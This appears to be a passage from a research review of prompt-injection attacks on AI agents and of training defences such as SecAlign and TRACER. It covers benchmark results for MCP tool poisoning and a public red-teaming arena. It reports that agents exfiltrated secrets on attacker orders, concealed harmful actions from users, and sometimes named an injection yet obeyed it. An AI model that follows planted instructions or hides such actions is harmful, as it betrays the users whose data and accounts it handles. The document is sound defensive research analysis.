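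The first tests used 208 short text tasks, with a planted instruction to print a fixed phrase. The strongest attacks, which used the model's weights to search for effective wording, succeeded 89 per cent of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97 per cent on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Training on good answers alone cut these rates to 27 and 45 per cent, and SecAlign cut them to 1 and 8 per cent. General answer quality did not fall.

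That last result did not hold for larger models with tools. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the trained model as an agent on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks that require tool calls, WASP has tasks that require navigating websites, and InjecAgent plants orders in the data that a simulated tool returns. The table gives percentages for the original model, SecAlign and the revised method, Meta-SecAlign.

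| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Success of wording optimised against the model, text tasks | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

SecAlign blocked every attack on AgentDojo, but the model completed almost none of the work. In training, SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. When this request came after a system message full of instructions, a trained model ignored the request and returned an empty answer.

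The revised method places about half the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. It also takes the preferred and rejected answers from the original model instead of an older one, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. The AgentDojo score then exceeded the original model's, but only for Llama-3.3-70B, which had often looped or failed to produce a usable tool call. On Qwen3.6-27B, completion fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent and attack success from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent. Losing about two points of completion is a small sacrifice for that much protection, and developers can adjust the balance after training by blending the original and defended weights.

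The protection remains narrow. In the last row of the table, an attacker who could use the model's weights to optimise the wording still succeeded nearly half the time, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is not solved. Few attackers of a commercial assistant have its weights, but those without them can adapt in other ways.

Other researchers have changed the loss. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a hierarchy of five ranks and a loss that treats violations at the top as more severe than those at the bottom.

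Google also published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Chen and colleagues cite it, along with the instruction hierarchy, for defences that give tool output a low priority. They tested two Gemini models by returning attacks through a tool. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. On a large set of text tasks with unrelated instructions planted in the data, the rates were 76.9 and 74.6 per cent. An attack on those tasks counted as successful if any of six versions worked, which raises the rates. Google's service may also include defences outside the model, so the results can't isolate the effect of training. Still, they suggest that a model can learn to resist planted tool calls without learning a general rule against instructions in data.

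### Harmful users and hostile tools

Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests from users. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sha, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group tested whether that kind of training also protects a model from its tools, and then trained for both threats together. They sort both user requests and tools into benign, malicious and sensitive. The model should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before carrying out sensitive ones.

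When a tool's response contains a malicious instruction, the model should alert the user and wait for a reply. The training environment supplies a random yes or no. If the format is correct, the reward is:

R = 1 if the model asks, and then acts after a yes or refrains after a no; otherwise R = 0

In the shop, the assistant would tell the customer that the lookup had returned an instruction to send an email, and ask whether to send it. This lets her learn of the attack, unlike the instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to ignore the instruction without mentioning it. But it also trains the model to send her history to a stranger if she approves, so the protection depends on her understanding the question.

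The researchers compared models that had no added training, models trained only against harmful users, and models trained against both harmful users and harmful tools. InjecAgent scores measure vulnerability, so lower is safer. The stronger version of the test adds emphatic wording to the planted order. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) measures correct tool calls, so higher is better.

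| Model and training | InjecAgent | InjecAgent, stronger version | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 36.8 | 54.2 | 95.3 |
| 7B, harmful users | 26.7 | 32.8 | 84.3 |
| 7B, users and tools | 28.3 | 17.6 | 91.3 |
| 14B, none | 12.4 | 43.6 | 95.5 |
| 14B, harmful users | 51.4 | 34.2 | 68.5 |
| 14B, users and tools | 3.0 | 1.2 | 67.3 |

Training the 14B model against harmful users raised its score on the researchers' own test of harmful user requests from 5.6 to 97.3, but made it about four times as vulnerable to its tools on the standard test. It became somewhat safer on the stronger version of that test, and the 7B model improved on both versions, so such training doesn't always backfire. Still, a model can get much better at refusing bad users without reliably getting better at resisting bad tools.

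Joint training gave the 14B model strong protection, but the model's score for correct tool calls fell by 28 points, and by almost 33 on a second version of that benchmark. Sha and colleagues describe the loss of utility as modest, which fits the 7B model's main score but not the 14B model's. On their own utility test, joint training improved both models.

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to refuse orders from tools, because harmlessness training teaches it to decline requests based on their content. Helpfulness training rewards it for carrying out other requests, including an order to email a purchase history. Unless some training examples make the source of a request matter, the model doesn't learn that it shouldn't take such an order from a lookup tool. General alignment training had not protected the commercial-grade models that SecAlign started from, since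 simple handwritten injections succeeded against them more than half the time. Those injections tried to make the models output a harmless phrase, so the result doesn't show how the models would have handled a planted request for something dangerous, which they could have refused based on content alone.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) offers a partial counterargument. Much modern training data consists of conversations with labelled roles, in which models usually follow the system message and the user. A model could learn to trust tools less from this alone. This may well give the labels some weight, but as a by-product of the format rather than of learning to avoid harm. The argument also fits poorly with the mock-tool experiments of Gros and Gleave, in which a tool label often made a judge easier to fool.

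Training on the hierarchy can help with harmful requests. Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system message and found that the original GPT-5-Mini gave unsafe answers 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the trained version. The policy turned a harmful request into a conflict between a higher-ranked instruction and a lower-ranked one, which the model had learned to resolve. Harmlessness training doesn't help with tools in the same way, because it doesn't teach the model whose instructions to follow.

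### The same attack in a different wrapper

A model may learn to distrust one kind of source and still trust another. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, tested this by giving a model a school mathematics problem, letting it answer, and then presenting text meant to change the answer. They kept the attack the same and varied its channel: a follow-up message in the conversation, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Their measure leaves out problems that the model couldn't solve in the first place:

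Attack success rate = (answers correct before the attack and wrong after it) / (answers correct before it)

Researchers tested six snapshots of a model, taken during training, against attacks in follow-up messages. The attacks succeeded 18 per cent of the time as messages and 53 per cent when the same text appeared as a retrieved document. The researchers suggest that documents seem more authoritative, but presenting the text as a document also changes its formatting and position, so the cause remains unclear. Whatever the cause, a test that delivers its attacks as chat messages is a poor guide to how a model would handle a compromised lookup tool.

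In TRACER, the model solves a problem, receives an attack through a sampled channel, and answers again. The reward depends on whether the second answer is correct, how good its reasoning is, and how much of the original reasoning survives, with a small penalty for needless length. The model also earns reward for keeping a correct answer when the new information is invalid and for correcting itself when the information is valid. A further loss term keeps key passages of the reasoning close to the original when the attack is invalid.

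Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on retrieved documents alone cut the success rate of attacks through documents from 65.5 to 6.1 per cent, with accuracy before the attack at 78 to 82 per cent. Rewarding only correct final answers would have cut it to 21.3 per cent, so the fuller reward and the extra loss term helped considerably. But attacks from a tool still succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time against the model that reached 6.1 per cent on documents. Training on tool output gave attack success rates between 15.0 and 20.2 per cent across all four channels. Training on both documents and tools gave 5.2 per cent for documents and an average of 13.9 per cent across the four channels, the lowest average of the 3B models.

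The attacks came from templates, and new attacks succeeded more often against the document-trained model. Reworded versions worked 10.0 per cent of the time, and versions written with the defence in mind worked 23.8 per cent of the time. The full training also covered only the 3B and 7B sizes of one model family. A wrong answer in arithmetic is very different from an unauthorised email, and the researchers warn against treating the method as a complete security boundary.

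TRACER addresses the risk that a model trained to distrust tools might ignore everything they return. In a further test, the retrieved or returned text contained useful evidence alongside an injection. The injection overturned 13.8 to 17.5 per cent of the trained model's correct answers, compared with 46.3 to 58.1 per cent for the original model. Without an injection, the trained model's accuracy on useful evidence was 81 to 83 per cent, so it was still using its sources.

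### Guidance that the user wants followed

An assistant that uses a document's facts but ignores all its orders will fail a user who wants some of those orders followed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows the assistant to follow them in some cases, such as when a programmer expects it to obey a project's guidance files. The tool examples in the 2024 hierarchy training instead taught the model never to follow an instruction in a tool result, and Wallace and colleagues left a finer rule to future work. Their over-refusal tests couldn't measure the resulting loss of usefulness, because the harmless instructions in those tests did not come from tools.

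SecAlign's examples are equally one-sided, since the preferred answer always ignores the instruction in the data. Chen and colleagues say that their revised method can't protect an agent that must decide which part of its input to follow. They did test a related skill, rewriting sentences that contain commands without carrying them out. The trained model did this correctly 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the original. Training had made it better at treating a command as text, which helps when a user wants a document translated or summarised but is the wrong behaviour when she wants the document's steps carried out.

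Sha and colleagues' method has the model ask the user, which is the obvious compromise, and its reward also penalises needless questions when both the request and the tool are benign. The model must still tell a benign tool from a malicious one. If the lookup returns a genuine request for the customer's missing flat number, a model that has learned to ignore every instruction from a tool will tell her that the parcel is on its way without asking for the number. A test that counts only successful attacks will not record this as a failure.

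## How much resistance differs between models

A shop that wants an assistant usually buys access to a finished model without seeing how its developer trained it. Comparing the resistance of the models on sale requires attacking all of them under the same conditions. Two large studies from 2026 did this. One automatically ran a fixed set of attacks on 18 models, and the other invited the public to hijack 13 models and counted the successes.

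### Eighteen models and a malicious server

Developers rarely write a whole host application themselves. Many build on an agent framework, a software library that connects to tools, passes text between them and the model, and executes the model's calls. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether these frameworks protect against a malicious MCP server or leave that to the model. Their 12 configurations were eleven popular frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

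In every run, the model had access to two servers. The legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and for sending and fetching data over the web. The malicious server simulated a package that a victim had installed believing it was safe. Its tools came with hidden instructions, typically to read a secret file and send it to the attacker. The user's request was always harmless. With 45 attack scenarios, there were 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a usable result.

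Earlier benchmarks for MCP counted an attack as successful once the model had written the matching tool call. Shaikh and Montaruli set up two checks on what happened next. One searched every call that the framework dispatched for the attacker's address or the secret. The other used a server standing in for the attacker's, which logged whatever reached it. A positive result on either check counted as a success:

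Attack success rate = 2,113 successes / (2,113 successes + 7,102 failures) = 22.9 per cent

The successes vary in severity. In 255 of them (12.1 per cent), the secret reached the attacker's server. In another 487 (23.0 per cent), the server received a request that did not contain the secret. The remaining 1,371 (64.9 per cent) counted only because the model dispatched a call. In 290 of these, the model read a planted file and sent nothing. In 1,067, it called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker would have received the contents of that call immediately, but the check required only that the call include the attacker's address. If only verified theft of the secret counted, the overall rate would be 2.8 per cent. The headline figure is therefore a better measure of how often models obeyed the attacker than of how often they leaked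 the secret.

The measurement was stable. A second full run changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points and gave the same verdict for 93.5 per cent of combinations. The differences between models, however, were very large.

| Developer | Attack success rate of each model, per cent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4; Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5; Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9; Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5 |
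| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0 |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3; Mistral Large 3: 43.7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8 |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7 |

### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, including OpenAI's bare interface at 25.3. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that checked a tool's description before passing it to the model. Since every model received the same instructions and tool definitions, they attribute all the resistance they observed to the models. A chi-squared test on the nine configurations is consistent with this (χ² = 3.30, p = 0.91). They present the test only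 as descriptive, because the same models and scenarios recur in every configuration and the results are therefore not independent.

The other three configurations differ for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6 per cent because it does not allow two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server copied the name of an honest tool, so 250 runs ended before the model had read anything, and the researchers scored them as resistant. Without those runs, the rate would be 25.0 per cent, the same as everywhere else. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent, because its software seldom completed the outgoing call, although the models still wrote it. In the product of three probabilities, AG2 lowered the chance that the host application executes the act without changing the chance that the model obeys.

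The smolagents framework did worst, at 34.4 per cent. It has the model write Python code and presents each tool as a Python object with its description attached as documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli think this format bypasses training that used ordinary tool definitions. If they are right, some of what a model learns about attacks is tied to the format they appeared in during training.

In these data, changing the model usually mattered far more than changing the framework, but not all the resistance came from the models. No framework checked for poisoned descriptions on purpose, though Pydantic AI and AG2 stopped attacks by accident. The averages also hide variation within single models. Across the nine similar configurations, a given model's rate varied by a median of 10.2 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5, so a company using Maverick would have good reason to care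 about its framework.

A model can also have a low rate because it seldom uses its tools or uses them badly, in which case it will fail to carry out the user's instructions as well as the attacker's. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often the models completed the user's task when there was no attack, so this explanation remains possible for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Each model's rate was the same in all nine similar configurations, which would fit either steady resistance or a general tendency to make few tool calls.

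Claude Fable 5's result has a different complication. In 68 of its runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. The researchers recorded these runs as errors and left them out of the rate. Fable 5's rate stays at 0.4 per cent if its errors count as resistance and rises to 13.5 per cent if they count as successful attacks. The higher figure overstates the attacker's success, since a blocked request leaks nothing. But the filter is separate from the model, so the blocked runs don't show what Fable 5 would have done without it. All the blocked runs came from two frameworks. The filter may also have blocked requests under the others, where an empty reply could have been counted as resistance.

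### Refusing, ignoring and narrating

Models often resisted attacks without openly refusing. Claude Opus 4.8 gave in to 8 of 530 attacks and issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, so it did not openly refuse in more than half of the runs that it resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly refused in only 17 of the 453 runs that it resisted. Open refusal is rarer still in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection in which no model refused explicitly in more than 1.0 per cent of runs. Counting only refusals would therefore badly underestimate resistance. A customer whose assistant has just ignored an attack will also often not learn that the order lookup is compromised.

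In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the attacker's text as a prompt injection and then made the call that served the attacker. If its words reflected what it had registered, it recognised the source of the order and obeyed anyway, so better recognition of roles would not have prevented these failures. Four runs are few, but they show that a warning in the model's reply does not prove that it did not carry out the attack. The most vulnerable models, including Nova Pro, Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, complied without any sign of having noticed the attack.

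### From tool descriptions to tool responses

Most of this evidence concerns a related problem, in which the attacker's text is in a tool's description rather than its response. This was the case in 26 of the 45 scenarios. Four more mention other routes, such as streamed data or notifications, but their text also arrived in a description, so they tested only whether a model would believe a claim about the route.

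The difference between descriptions and responses matters because a model has to follow a tool's description to some extent to use the tool correctly, whereas a response is only supposed to provide information. Instructions planted in a description could therefore be harder to reject, so the 22.9 per cent should not be used to estimate the risk from a corrupted order lookup. The published rates by attack class have no separate entry for instructions planted in a tool's ordinary results. The nearest is "confused deputy", which tricks a trusted program into using its own permissions for somebody else. Shaikh and Montaruli list it among the attacks that use responses and notifications. It succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time, close to the 27.2 per cent for poisoned descriptions, which is weak evidence that the channel made little difference.

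The wording and form of the attack made a larger difference. Attacks through a tool's parameters, the values a model fills in when it calls the tool, succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time. Orders in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance duty succeeded 66.0 per cent of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of weaker safety training outside English. Text hidden in invisible characters never worked in 209 runs, and false protocol-level claims of authority worked 3.3 per cent of the time.

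The findings about software apply more directly to tool responses. Like tool descriptions, MCP responses enter the model's context without validation, so a framework that passes on a poisoned description will also pass on a poisoned delivery note in a response. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner reads descriptions only once, when a tool is registered, so it can't help with a response that is new on every call.

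The researchers reported their findings in five disclosures to four organisations, which rejected all five as outside their responsibility. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host application should review tool calls. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on information unchanged and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, replying about its AutoGen framework, pointed out that the attacker must already control the server and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, the company behind Haystack, similarly expects users to vet outside servers, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

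These replies are reasonable for a server that is malicious from the start, since installing any hostile software is dangerous. They don't cover an honest server that returns a stranger's text. The shop could vet its lookup thoroughly and still receive a gift message that contains an instruction to the model. Nobody in the chain has agreed to check that message, and Shaikh and Montaruli note that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection. Eight of the 18 models in their test had names without a fixed version date, so the provider can change the model behind the name, which can change how well it resists injection.

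### A competition with hidden successes

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, comes closer to the corrupted lookup because attackers planted text in the content a model reads as it works. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced the results and named the British and American governments' AI institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as design partners. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, 8,648 of which succeeded.

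Each participant picked a scenario and one of the models, whose names the organisers hid. The screen showed the system message, the user's request, the tool's response with an empty slot, and the harmful action the participant had to bring about. The participant filled the slot, saw how the model replied, and could try again with new text. Somebody who plants a message in a real shop's database sees none of this, but participants were limited to one injection per attempt, with no further exchange.

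An attack succeeded only if the model made the harmful call and the final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, but the existing reviews contain a planted instruction to post one star instead. A program first checked whether the model had made the harmful call. Another language model then scored the final reply against criteria for that scenario, such as whether the assistant gave no sign of having noticed the injection, or whether it told the user the five-star review was up. If the assistant posted one star but mentioned the planted instruction, the attack failed.

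Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count only harmful actions that the model also concealed, so both models took harmful actions more often than the rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and met the concealment criteria in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in 24 per cent of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is therefore about eight times that of Opus 4.5 when concealment is ignored, compared with seventeen times in the published figures. The higher figures are the relevant ones for the shop if the action is to email a purchase history to a stranger, because the customer loses her privacy whether or not the assistant mentions it.

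The organisers describe the rates as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to a single injection, since participants could see so much. That is doubtful, because the concealment requirement and the way they counted attempts both lower the rate. The total included every chat, even early drafts, so a participant who failed nine times and then succeeded contributed a rate of 10 per cent. Participants found at least one successful hidden attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

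Scenarios with ordinary tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82 per cent, followed by those in which the model operated a computer screen, at 3.13 per cent, and coding, at 2.51 per cent. But Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on screens than with tools (1.1 against 0.6 per cent), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse (16.2 against 8.9 per cent). The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding agents, and they suspect that these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. If so, familiarity may partly explain the lower coding rate.

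One of the 13 models, a 70B model, was trained specifically to resist this threat. Its training method, SecAlign, had stopped almost every attack from the AgentDojo benchmark in tests by Chen and colleagues. The Arena organisers' curated collection of successful attacks includes 217 against the SecAlign model and 44 against Opus 4.5, although the SecAlign model faced fewer scenarios because it can't read images. Attackers in the Arena could see the conversation and revise their text, and they found many successful attacks that the benchmark had missed.

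### Attacks that carry over

After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Success depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weak model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes the same one-way pattern.

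An attacker can therefore develop text against the most resistant model they have access to, then try it on an assistant whose model they don't know. Overall, 2.5 per cent of the attacks in the collection succeeded against Opus 4.5, and 53 per cent against Qwen3 VL. Most of the attacks came from weaker models, because those had yielded more of them, so a strong model's low score partly reflects how the collection was put together.

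The pattern suggests that models share weaknesses and differ mainly in how many of those weaknesses their training has covered. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Forged reasoning was the most successful strategy the organisers identified, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' experiments, but its success rate of 4.3 per cent was only slightly higher than the 3 to 4 per cent of most other strategies. Attacks didn't always work again when the organisers repeated them on the models they had originally beaten, so all these figures contain some noise from running each attack only once.

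### Size, capability, generation and developer

Model size explains little of the difference in either study. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, was more vulnerable to the malicious server than Ministral 3, with 14 billion (43.7 against 34.3 per cent), and Gemma 3, with 27 billion, was far less vulnerable than both. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its generation, did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the Arena and slightly better against the malicious server. Very small and older models seem to be more vulnerable. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into compliance documents. Between 84 and 90 per cent of attacks succeeded against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and 10.7 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. Those models also differ in age and developer, so size may not be the reason.

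Capability predicts resistance slightly better. The Arena's organisers compared each model's attack rate with its score on the GPQA Diamond science questions and found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). More capable models tended to be more resistant, but with only 13 models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance, and a moderate relationship can't be ruled out either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent, but their attack rates were 8.5 and 4.8 per cent. Shaikh and Montaruli raise the opposite possibility, that models become easier to hijack as they get better at following instructions. Mistral's models would fit that idea, but Anthropic's newest models, which are both the company's most capable and its most resistant, would not.

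Newer models are more resistant in only some families, so a new version is not evidence of better resistance until someone has tested it. Against the malicious server, Anthropic's Sonnet line fell from 14.5 per cent to 1.9 between versions 4.5 and 5, while Mistral's large model rose from 21.6 to 43.7 between versions 2 and 3. When the Arena's organisers replayed their collected attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. In a later benchmark quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Claude Opus 5 did better than every other model tested, but GPT-5.6 Sol did the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

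Even the real improvements may partly reflect familiarity with the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, and they acknowledge that a low rate may partly reflect similar attacks in a model's training. Newer models have had more opportunity to be trained on such attacks. The Arena's organisers give each developer the attacks that beat its models, which helps with defence but makes later tests with similar attacks easier. A model could do very well on both tests and still be vulnerable to an unpublished approach.

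The developer is the best of the four predictors, but it is still unreliable. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates in both studies, and Gray Swan had singled out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more resistant than most after an earlier competition in which rates ranged from 1.47 to 6.49 per cent. Amazon's Nova models did poorly in both studies. But the rates for DeepSeek's two models differed by 40 percentage points against the malicious server, and those for OpenAI's two differed by 26. Google's models included the most vulnerable one in the Arena and one of the most resistant in the MCP study.

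Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each provider's investment in alignment is the main cause, and the Arena's organisers similarly point to the training recipe. Neither group measured investment or compared recipes. Training is the explanation left after size, capability and age failed to account for the differences. It is plausible, given how much targeted training changed single models in the experiments of Guo and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. It would also explain why models from one company can differ so much, as they may not have had the same training. Reasoning before answering may also account for some of the differences. Of the replayed attacks, 30 per cent succeeded against the version of Kimi K2 that reasons and 35 per cent against the version that doesn't, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model. The Arena disabled reasoning by default, so its results can't show whether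 reasoning matters.

### Why the rates don't line up

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only models tested in both studies. Anthropic has also published a test of its own models as browser agents, in which an automated attacker tried and combined many known techniques. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The browser figures are for models without added safeguards.

| Model | Malicious MCP server | Arena | Browser test |
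|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 0.5 | 8.0 |

Sonnet 4.5 looks fourteen times as vulnerable in the MCP study as in the Arena, but nearly all of that difference comes from how the two studies measured it. The MCP study counted an attack as successful if the model dispatched a call or even just read a planted file, while the Arena required a specific harmful action and a reply that hid it. The MCP study ran each finished attack once in each configuration, whereas the Arena counted every draft a participant tried. Most of the MCP attacks were written in advance into tool descriptions, while the Arena's participants wrote theirs into content and watched the result. The Arena's organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters, but the MCP study left at least one running. Some of these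 differences raise the Arena's rate and others lower it. Nobody has measured their effects separately, so one rate can't be converted into the other.

Nova Pro's 49.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5 per cent don't show that Gemini is safer, because they come from different tests and each figure can only be compared with others from the same test. Even two tests by the same company can give different rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack from another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, about nine times the model's rate in the Arena.

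When the gap between models is wide, their ranking changes less from test to test than their attack success rates do. Anthropic's recent models do better than most others in each of the comparisons between developers here. Narrow gaps can reverse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results for indirect injection on the three versions of GPT-5.6. Luna was the most resistant at 2.94 per cent, followed by Terra at 3.32 and Sol at 3.77. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, where the attacker had up to fifteen attempts, Sol was the most resistant of the three and Luna the least. A shop choosing between Sol and Luna would need to run attacks on its own assistant, with its own tools, to find out which result applied.

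## How the result depends on the task and the request

Suppose the shop has chosen a model and tests it by planting instructions in the lookup's replies. The measured success rate depends on the test as well as the model. The same model may ignore an instruction in one part of its context and follow it in another, and its resistance also varies with its task and the customer's request.

### The same words in two places

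In most of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks, the order was in a tool's description, whereas a corrupted lookup puts it in a tool's output. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They used the AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks cover banking, the Slack messaging service, travel and office work. For each combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they gave the agent one tool that the attacker controlled. They ran each combination twice, once with the attacker's order added to the tool's output and once with the same text added to its description. Everything else stayed the same, including the test for whether the attack had succeeded.

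The place made little difference on average, but individual models differed widely and in opposite directions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four settings.

| Model | Order in the tool's output | Order in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Average of 13 models | 37.5 | 31.5 |

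Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the attack moved from outputs to descriptions. A shop that compared GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Flash on poisoned descriptions would choose GPT-4.1, which does far worse against corrupted outputs. Most models had no hidden weakness this large. Testing only outputs underestimated the worse of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4.

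A model's weaker place tended to stay the same from one setting to another. Sakib and colleagues used three settings to predict the weaker place in the fourth and were right 76.9 per cent of the time. A shop could therefore learn something from tests of the same model on other work. Results from some providers' models poorly predicted the results from another provider's models.

The experiment shows that where an attack is placed changes the result, but not why. Training may have covered one place and not the other. For example, the original instruction-hierarchy training included instructions planted in search results. That would fit GPT-5.4's score of zero on attacks in tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer and has the opposite weakness. Exposure may also matter, because a model reads every tool description before it starts but reads a tool's output only after calling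 the tool. A model that never called the attacker's tool would score zero without having resisted an attack. The attacks also used mainly one family of wording, and other wording might produce different gaps.

### The job being done

The success rate also varied by setting. When the attacker's instruction was in a tool's output, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92 per cent of the Slack runs and 20 per cent of the office runs. The attacker's goals also differ between those settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the user's work alone.

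*INFUSE* allows a better comparison because it plants the same attacks in many tasks. It has 40 long tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. The agent works in an isolated container and types one command per turn. The 56 attack scenarios aim to steal data, alter data without permission, gain extra privileges, damage a system or its safeguards, or bring in untrusted software. The attacker's text may appear in a file, a file name, a configuration file, an archive or the output of a command. *INFUSE* covers 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them with no added defence.

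In the undefended runs, a judge model classified 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful, averaged across the models tested. Automatic checks for physical traces, such as a stolen file or a changed credential, put the success rate at 15.4 per cent. The judge model's figure is probably too low. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had complied, although the researchers had deliberately chosen part of that sample from disputed cases.

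The rate varied more than tenfold between tasks. It was 51.6 per cent for a technical writing task, 49.9 for organising files and 4.6 for processing images, while the ten bug-fixing tasks ranged from 6.9 to 14.8. The rate was not reliably lower for security tasks. One of the highest, 49.1 per cent, was for finding and removing insecure cryptography from a project.

The researchers looked more closely at five of the most vulnerable tasks. All five required the agent to read through its environment before acting, offered several places to plant text, and made the planted instruction seem like a plausible part of the work. But the researchers chose these tasks after seeing the results and did not examine a matching group of resistant tasks, so these features may be just as common where attacks fail. They also could not run the same models and attacks on every task.

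Attack success was higher for models whose runs on the same tasks without an attack were longer on average (r ≈ 0.50), but within a single model, the correlation between length and success was about zero. This is evidence against the idea that longer runs are riskier because they give the agent more chances to read something hostile, since a given model would then be hijacked more often in its longer runs. Models that take many steps may differ from the others in some way that also makes them more likely to obey an attacker. Neither correlation shows what would happen if a developer made the same model do the same job in fewer steps.

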